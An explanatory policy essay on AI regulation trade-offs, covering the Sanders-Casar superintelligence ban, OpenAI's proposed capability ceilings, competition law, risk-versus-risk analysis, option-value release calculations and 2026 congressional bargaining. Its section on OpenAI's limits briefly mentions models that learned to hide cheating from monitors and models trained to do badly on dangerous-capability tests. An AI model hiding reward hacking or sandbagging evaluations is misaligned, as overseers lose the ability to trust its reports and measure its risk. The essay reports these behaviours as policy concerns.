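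### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most severe of the current proposals on 23 September 2026, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

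The sponsors argue that the companies can't be trusted to stop by themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised at some point to halt or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which paused parts of its work on leading models after the Hugging Face break-in, though it chose what to pause and for how long.

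Part of the bill would affect the leading AI companies most. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) notes that the bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already do both. Read literally, the bill would take the best models away from the companies that built them. The ban on possession might also cover anyone who had downloaded a strong open model. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that opposes most new regulation, but its reading here follows from the bill's wording.

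Congress would decide what to ban and leave nearly every other decision to the department. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, and an expert board would advise the department, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would give a lot of power to one cabinet department, whose head would answer to the president. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled, or favour companies that had been politically helpful.

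Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention appeals. A company refused a charter could normally ask a federal court to review the decision, as with most US agency decisions, but the case could take many months, and judges tend to defer to officials on technical danger. A hospital that lost a model it relied on would have a weaker claim, because the department's order would be addressed to someone else. Individuals who violated the act could face up to 20 years in prison, even if they were only reckless, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action to dissolve it.

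Competition law would do little to restrain this, because companies that obey a federal statute are not conspiring with each other. US law also generally protects companies that lobby for a rule, even when they hope it will hurt a rival. Any protection for smaller developers would have to be in the bill itself. For example, the bill could set deadlines for the department's decisions, require it to publish its reasons, and allow an independent tribunal to overrule it.

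The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI. That bill might win some Republican votes, but it would still be hard to decide which research it covers, since AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies.

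### The limits OpenAI proposed

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a very different proposal on 30 November 2026. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI had already called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop" in its *AI policy window*.

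Such a limit needs a measure, and they suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better prediction. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. If a model assigned two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words.

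Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could keep training its model this way without breaking the agreement. It would then rely more on the kind of training in which models have learned to hide their cheating from monitors. The measure would also not capture gains from giving a model better tools or more time to think. Testing models on dangerous tasks, such as building a working attack, would be harder to get around, though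 developers might then train models to do badly on the tests.

Under an agreement of this sort, the laboratories would set the limits and might also judge each other's safeguards, so competitors would decide whether a rival may release a better product. Neither the public nor a company outside the agreement would have a right of appeal. The company could complain to a competition authority or a court, but those bodies would consider whether the agreement broke the law, not whether the limit was appropriate.

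A ceiling has one advantage over a licence, which is that it holds back the leading companies while others catch up. That advantage disappears if proving that safeguards are adequate costs so much that only the richest companies can exceed the ceiling.

### What competition law allows

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to build better products could easily count as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' society's rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers competing on price would design unsafe structures. The court ruled that competitors can't defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended an agreed limit by saying that racing to build AI is dangerous would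 be making much the same argument.

Rivals can also abuse a genuine safety standard. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against plastic pipe, a cheaper competitor, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court held that antitrust laws could apply to this campaign, even though many governments routinely copied the association's standards into law.

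European competition law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", except some that benefit consumers and leave enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI laboratories that agreed to limit development would have a better case for an exemption, because their agreement would be meant to make people safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made the air dirtier, but they would still have to prove that they qualified.

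Companies have several safer options. Each can set and publish its own limit. They can usually share information about a safety flaw if they don't discuss prices or product plans. They can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement made under government supervision. This last option offers the strongest legal protection, and it would also let officials include smaller developers and outside scientists. But it would limit companies' power partly by shifting it to the government, which would gain a say in who may build what.

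### When concentration is the catastrophe

The harms from restriction have so far been mostly near-term: higher prices, worse terms and services withdrawn without warning. But concentration of power could also lead to catastrophe, because a small group with exclusive use of the most capable AI might take control of a country and keep it. Everyone else would then have lost control of AI, just as they would if an AI had taken over.

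Barak describes how this could happen in a democracy. A leader who wants to persecute opponents needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI systems could do the same work without such resistance. Barak has called this a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax agency. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they might be unable to keep up.

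He would solve this by giving strong models to the people who oversee governments, including legislators, courts, the press and ordinary citizens, rather than by giving AI systems good enough character to refuse. One reason is that a model in a classified setting has too little information to determine whether it is helping with a power grab. His employer sells such models, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument would apply equally to any company's models.

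This makes the conflict much harder to resolve than a choice between cheaper AI and safer AI. Restricting advanced models to the government and a few trusted firms lowers the risk that a terrorist or a careless start-up causes a catastrophe, but raises the risk that the government or those firms cause one. Nobody has good estimates of either probability. A government that fears rivals abroad will also be reluctant to share power at home. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

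One way to reduce the conflict is to separate building a model from using and checking it. A rule could allow only a few organisations to train the most dangerous models, but require them to give courts, legislators and independent researchers secure access on terms the builders don't control. Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions to do part of this work, with enough money and computing power to do advanced research and advise policymakers. They point to patents, which protect an inventor for a time in exchange for publishing the invention, and to medicine, where outsiders help decide whether a company's drug is safe.

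Asawa and Gonzalez's plan would give the public far more people who understand these systems but don't work for the firms that build them. Its weak point is funding, because they want the government, industry and philanthropists to back the institutions permanently, and the institutions would have to watch both government and industry. An endowment paid in advance, which neither could withdraw, would give the institutions more freedom to criticise their funders, though they would still depend on others to sell them chips and electricity.

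## Deciding when one policy must serve both aims

A better design sometimes removes a conflict. For example, if a rule lets only a few organisations build advanced AI, secure access for courts and researchers might remove the conflict it creates. When nobody has such a design ready, a government or developer has to decide how much of one risk to accept to lower the other. Regulators of medicines, cars and pollution have made decisions like this for decades, and AI policy can borrow most of their methods.

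### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, argued that American campaigns to protect health and the environment too often create new risks while reducing old ones. Tumney's review of the book, *Risk versus risk*, lists cases including hormone treatment at menopause, pesticides, drinking water and fuel-efficient cars (a lighter car burns less fuel but protects its passengers less well in a crash). Graham and Wiener sort these countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people, and all four combinations occur in AI.

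| Type | Harm | People | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A filter meant to prevent hacking stops Hugging Face from getting help with its own break-in |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Monitoring protects chatbot users from an attack but costs them privacy |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Publishing a jailbreak after one developer's fix leaves other developers' customers exposed |
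| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Publishing weights helps job applicants whom a biased model would reject, and helps criminals attack hospitals |

The Hugging Face case is only loosely an offset, because a break-in at one company is far smaller than an attack on a power grid.

The comparison a decision needs depends on the type of tradeoff. In an offset, analysts can count one thing, such as successful break-ins with and without the filter. In a substitution, they have to compare unlike harms, but the same people bear both and could say which they would rather risk. A transfer may leave the total harm unchanged but shift it to other people. A transformation changes both the kind of harm and who bears it, which is one reason the argument over open weights is so hard to settle.

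Graham and Wiener advise decision-makers to compare the two risks by their probability, the number of people exposed, the quality of the evidence, and the kind, distribution and timing of the harm. For AI, these comparisons rarely all give the same answer. Discrimination and fraud are already happening and there is good evidence of them, while a catastrophe would affect far more people but may never happen.

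A catalogue of side effects can make them seem more common than they are. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple conceded that nobody knew how often safety rules merely move a risk, and thought that many, perhaps most, cause no conspicuous shift. Opponents of a rule can also misuse the method. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes American environmentalists who believed that risk analysis got in the way of regulation. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency had removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly because leaders of environmental groups wanted this. AI companies could misuse the method too, since anybody can name a countervailing risk for almost any rule. A company that names one should also have to estimate its size.

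### As many instruments as targets

The economist Jan Tinbergen explained in 1952 that to hit several independent targets exactly, a government needs at least as many independent instruments, meaning policies it can set separately. This is why one policy so often fails to hit two targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 points and near-term harm by 3. It can only adjust the strictness of a safety filter. Each step of strictness lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 points but raises near-term harm by 1, because the filter blocks more legitimate users. Meeting the catastrophe target takes five steps, which raise near-term harm by 5 points, so no setting meets both targets.

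Now suppose the regulator adds vetting, which lets legitimate users past the filter. Each unit of vetting lowers near-term harm by 2 points and doesn't affect the risk of catastrophe. If s is strictness and v is vetting, meeting the targets requires 2s = 10 for catastrophe and 2v - s = 3 for near-term harm, so s = 5 and v = 4. Even if each unit of vetting also raised the risk of catastrophe by half a point, because some attackers got through, the regulator could still meet both targets with a stricter filter (about 6.1) and more vetting (about 4.6).

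The added instrument has to work differently from the old one. A second filter that blocked the same people for the same reasons would have the same effect as making the first one stricter. Tiered access meets this requirement because it depends on who the user is.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows Tinbergen's rule fairly closely. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police, must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate set of duties. The Act presumes that these models pose large-scale risks if their training used more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

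In the EU, a small program that ranks CVs can face strict rules about bias without a pointless test for bioweapons knowledge. If the EU had relied on a compute threshold alone, its rules would not have covered the program. A very large model inside a hiring product can be subject to both the bias rules and the testing requirement.

Governments can also change separate duties independently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for hiring and similar systems until as late as December 2027, but its proposal left in force the duties for the largest models, which had applied since August 2025. This flexibility is a disadvantage for people worried about near-term harm, because a government can postpone the protections they want while leaving others in place.

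Additional instruments need not regulate AI. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on policy trade-offs, argues for resilience much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. AI mostly worsens existing problems, many of which have neglected remedies, such as better ventilation, wastewater monitoring and spare capacity for making vaccines. Mobile phone companies could make it harder to fake a caller's number. A prompt appeal against an unfair parole decision helps the prisoner whether the decision came from a biased judge or a biased program.

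This is good advice, and people can follow it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But the essay acknowledges that most such remedies are partial, and against a loss of control it can only recommend more research. Governments also neglected these remedies before AI, so a developer that publishes a dangerous model because better ventilation would limit the damage is relying on ventilation that has not been installed.

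Tinbergen's rule also doesn't determine how ambitious each target should be. When there isn't enough money or time to reach both targets, someone still has to compare the two risks.

### Expected loss and the value of waiting

The usual way to compare present AI harms with a possible AI catastrophe starts with expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 1,000,000 units has an expected loss of 1,000 units a year.

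The break-even probability is the added probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the benefit. If publishing a model brings 50 units of benefit a year and a catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, the break-even probability is 50 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. This makes the question easier, because officials only have to agree on whether publication would add more or less than 1 in 20,000, not on how likely a catastrophe is.

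Neither calculation allows for learning more before deciding. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher addressed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the owner should count the loss of this option against developing now, even if the owner cares only about average results and not about risk.

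Waiting is useful only if acting now would be hard to undo and new information is coming that could change the decision. Publishing a model's weights is clearly hard to undo. Whether a delay would produce such information depends on the tests, and six months would be wasted if nobody examined the model in that time.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish a new model's weights. Publication would bring 50 units of benefit a year, for instance through outside scrutiny and better privacy, and a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. If a unit were worth $1 million, the benefit would be $50 million a year and the harm $1 trillion.

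Nobody knows yet whether the model can give real help with a weapon. The probability that it can is p. Publishing the model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophe if it can give such help, and 1 in 1,000,000 if it can't. Six months of testing would show whether it can, and the developer would then publish only if the risk was low.

Publishing now yields the benefit minus the average expected loss. The dangerous kind of model has an expected loss of 1,000 a year and the other kind 1 a year, so the result over one year is 50 - 1,000p - (1 - p). If the developer waits, it gets nothing for six months. It then publishes with probability 1 - p, which yields a half-year benefit of 25 minus a half-year expected loss of 0.5, so the expected result of waiting is 24.5 × (1 - p).

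| Choice | Result if p = 10% | Result if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | -50.9 | 29.02 |
| Wait six months, then decide | 22.05 | 24.01 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

At 10% the developer should wait, and at 2% it should publish now. The choice flips near p = 2.5%.

Arrow and Fisher's point is easiest to see when p is just above that figure. If p is 4%, publishing now yields 9.04, which is better than never publishing. A developer that compared only those two options would publish now, even though waiting yields 23.52.

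The tests don't have to be perfect. If they detected only 80% of dangerous models, waiting would yield 12.55 at p = 10%, still much better than publishing now. The value of p above which waiting is better would rise only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.8%.

The table leaves out another option, in which the developer offers the model through its own servers for six months and publishes the weights afterwards if the tests go well. Suppose users get half the benefit this way and the developer's filters and monitoring remove nine-tenths of the added risk. The result is then about 29.5 at p = 10% and 35.5 at p = 2%, which is better in both cases than publishing now or waiting. At 10%, this option beats plain waiting as long as the safeguards remove at least three-quarters of the risk. The dispute is then about how well the safeguards work, which testers can measure more directly than how dangerous the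 model is.

### Beyond the first year

A one-year calculation leaves out most of the consequences of publishing irreversibly. Waiting loses half a year's benefit once, while a mistaken release adds risk every year for as long as people can use the weights. Over ten years with the same yearly figures, publishing now at p = 2% yields about 290 and waiting yields about 456, so the developer should wait after all. Waiting becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 0.26%, roughly a tenth of the one-year threshold.

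Ten years is probably too long a horizon, though, because open models soon catch up with closed ones. Under the marginal-risk test, if another developer would publish an equally capable model next year, this developer's weights would add little benefit or risk after that. The right horizon is roughly the time until someone else publishes an equivalent model. Developers have an interest in claiming that this will happen soon, and if they all release their weights because of that claim, they will make it true.

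The example also leaves out who bears the loss of 25 units during the wait. In practice, the loss falls on particular people, such as an applicant whom a biased model turns down in the months before outside researchers can examine the model.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The developer's choice depends on whether p is above or below 2.5%, but nobody can measure p, and no known test can distinguish 2% from 3%. A company that wants to publish can adopt 2%, a critic can adopt 3%, and both can defend their estimates.

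The calculation is still useful because it shows how much a developer would lose from each mistake. Waiting when the model is harmless loses 24.5 units. Publishing at once when p is 10% leaves the developer about 73 units worse off on average than waiting, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, the expected result is -950 units. A developer that can't estimate p therefore has good reason to wait.

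But that reasoning depends on the size of the catastrophe, which is just as uncertain. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000,000, even the dangerous model would have an expected loss of only 10 units a year and would be worth publishing.

Larger figures cause a worse problem. Suppose an analyst counts human extinction as a loss of a trillion units, to include everybody who would never be born. The harmless kind of model, with its 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then has an expected loss of 1,000,000 a year. No benefit to people alive today could outweigh that, so the method would rule out every release and give near-term harm no weight. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Somebody could also assert a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the same model would help prevent an extinction, and the method would then require immediate publication. The decision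 therefore depends on which tiny probabilities people assert.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. If 1,000 releases each add a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, together they add about 1 in 1,000, even though a cut-off could exclude each one. It seems better to require some evidence for a probability before including it in the calculation, such as a test result or a plausible account of how the attack would work. But this rule may also exclude dangers that appear only once a system is powerful enough to hide them, since these are among the dangers with the least evidence.

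Expected loss also adds everybody's gains and losses together, so a large benefit to a company's customers can outweigh a danger to people who never used the product and had no say in its release. This objection is weaker for an offset or a substitution, where the same people bear both risks, and strongest for a risk transformation. A developer can insure against some harms, and courts can order it to pay for them, but nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic that kills millions. Measures against catastrophe raise the same objection when their burden falls on a few, such as the hospitals that lost Fable 5 overnight without having agreed to give it up for everybody else's safety.

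### Rules that avoid the calculation

Decision-makers who distrust these calculations can adopt a fixed threshold. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI developer could similarly promise in advance not to release any model that shows a specified dangerous skill in testing, which would make the rule harder to relax as a launch date approaches.

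However, setting a threshold requires weighing the risks, and whoever sets it may not explain how they did so. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its valves and pumps, but AI has no comparable set of parts. Even when a threshold is published, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR, for example, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning line that the company judged they had not yet reached.

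Precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A stronger version would forbid a release until the developer had shown it to be safe. This makes sense when only one option is dangerous, but in a conflict both are. A strict filter may leave a hospital without help during an attack, and a loose one may assist the attacker, so the rule forbids both. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote the preface to *Risk vs. Risk*, later made this his main argument against the strong version. Supporters can reply that precaution should favour avoiding the irreversible harm, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's advice.

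Rights rule out some trade-offs whatever the benefit. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result. A provider can't defend such a system by showing that it would also help catch terrorists. Bans like this protect people whom a majority might otherwise sacrifice, and they answer the objection about people who never chose the risk.

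Almost everything exposes somebody to some risk, so if people had an absolute right not to face any added chance of death, nobody could drive a car or publish a virology textbook. A workable right needs a threshold for how large a risk violates it. Rights also conflict. One right might protect a user's privacy and another a stranger's life, but neither settles whether a company should report a disturbing conversation to the police.

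Each of these rules therefore works best in a limited role. Rights can rule out a few options at the start, and a threshold can hold a developer to a decision it made calmly. Within those limits, the calculation is most useful for comparing versions of a measure whose effects can be roughly estimated.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that people worried about near-term harm and those worried about advanced AI could often support the same policy for different reasons. They borrowed the idea from constitutional law, where it is called an "incompletely theorized agreement". It suits cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example, since governments with very different philosophies endorsed the same list of rights.

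Stix and Maas looked to earlier technologies for evidence that experts achieve more when they are united. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for altering DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Specialists in nanotechnology, by contrast, had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. Three cases can't show that agreement caused the successes, and experts may find it easier to agree when the policy they want is already achievable.

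One of their proposed areas for cooperation is caution in publishing research that others could misuse. Some people would support this caution because they fear crime and the abuse of vulnerable groups, and others because they fear the open development of advanced AI.

That example also shows the method's limit. Both groups can endorse caution in general, but they disagree about publishing the weights of a capable model, because many people who study discrimination see publication as a protection. In a real conflict, the two sides disagree about the measure as well as the reasons for it. Stix and Maas recognise the related danger that the two sides may agree on a phrase such as "responsible development" without ever agreeing on a policy. They also warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and that a hasty one can cut short a discussion that might have produced something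 better.

The method is more useful for choosing between versions of a measure. People who want evidence that victims can use and people who want early warning of dangerous systems can both support layered disclosure, in which an independent reader checks a company's public summary against the full report. They don't need to agree on which use of the report matters more.

### Bargaining in Congress

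People who disagree about which policies to adopt, and why, can still make a deal in which each side gives way on something it cares less about. They don't have to weigh privacy against mass death. The main attempt at such a deal in the United States combined child-safety rules with federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

Technology companies want pre-emption because it would replace dozens of state rules with one, but they have struggled to get it on its own. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter, narrower moratorium but withdrew her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.

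In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of her own. It would create one federal rulebook and give AI developers a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. It included the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would place a similar duty on online platforms used by children, and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict digital copies of a person's voice or face. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced systems for loss of control and use as weapons. The draft therefore addressed both near-term harm and catastrophe, although the programme's listed tasks were evaluation and data collection, not blocking a system's release.

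Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June the White House was offering to support KOSA, NO FAKES and age checks if Congress would override some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that this meant "blanket pre-emption". The James Madison Institute, which opposed the deal, reported that her office called it "subject-matter" pre-emption, limited to certain subjects.

This bargain would not meet the test for a conflict, because a rule that makes a chatbot safer for children doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and Congress could pass it alone. The clause that politicians attached to the rule would be dangerous if it cancelled state laws on catastrophe, such as California's SB 53, so its scope matters more than anything else in the package. If the clause covered only child safety and digital copies of people, those state laws would probably survive. A broader clause could remove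 them and put little in their place.

Other proposals offered some protection against catastrophe in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years and require certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the time limit is sensible because states could legislate again once they knew more, although three years is a long time in this field.

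In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That trade could reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, because the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, whereas a federal regulator could stop a dangerous release. But it would also concentrate that power in Washington, so if an administration were reluctant to use it, the whole country would be left without that protection.

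None of these bargains held. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uneasy about overriding state laws and that White House factions disagreed over how far to go. On 29 June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that the package left out the duty of care and that key senators gave it little chance in that form. By mid-September Congress had reached no consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

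At the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted no law that combined pre-emption with child safety. Some child-safety measures were moving separately. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate's annual defence bill included a proposal to let more victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms. In January, the Senate had passed a bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up.

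Bargaining gives weight to people with votes or money, who may not be the people at risk. Children can't vote, but they have well-organised advocates and the sympathy of nearly every legislator. People who would die in a future catastrophe have far fewer advocates, and those abroad have no representative in Congress. A deal can also burden people in the US who had no part in it. Privacy advocates warned that age checks could require intrusive data collection from adults as well as children, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

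Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what any legislation will look like, but they expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats also gained six governorships, and many of the party's candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want federal pre-emption, and the people it protects would have more to lose from a careless deal that granted it.
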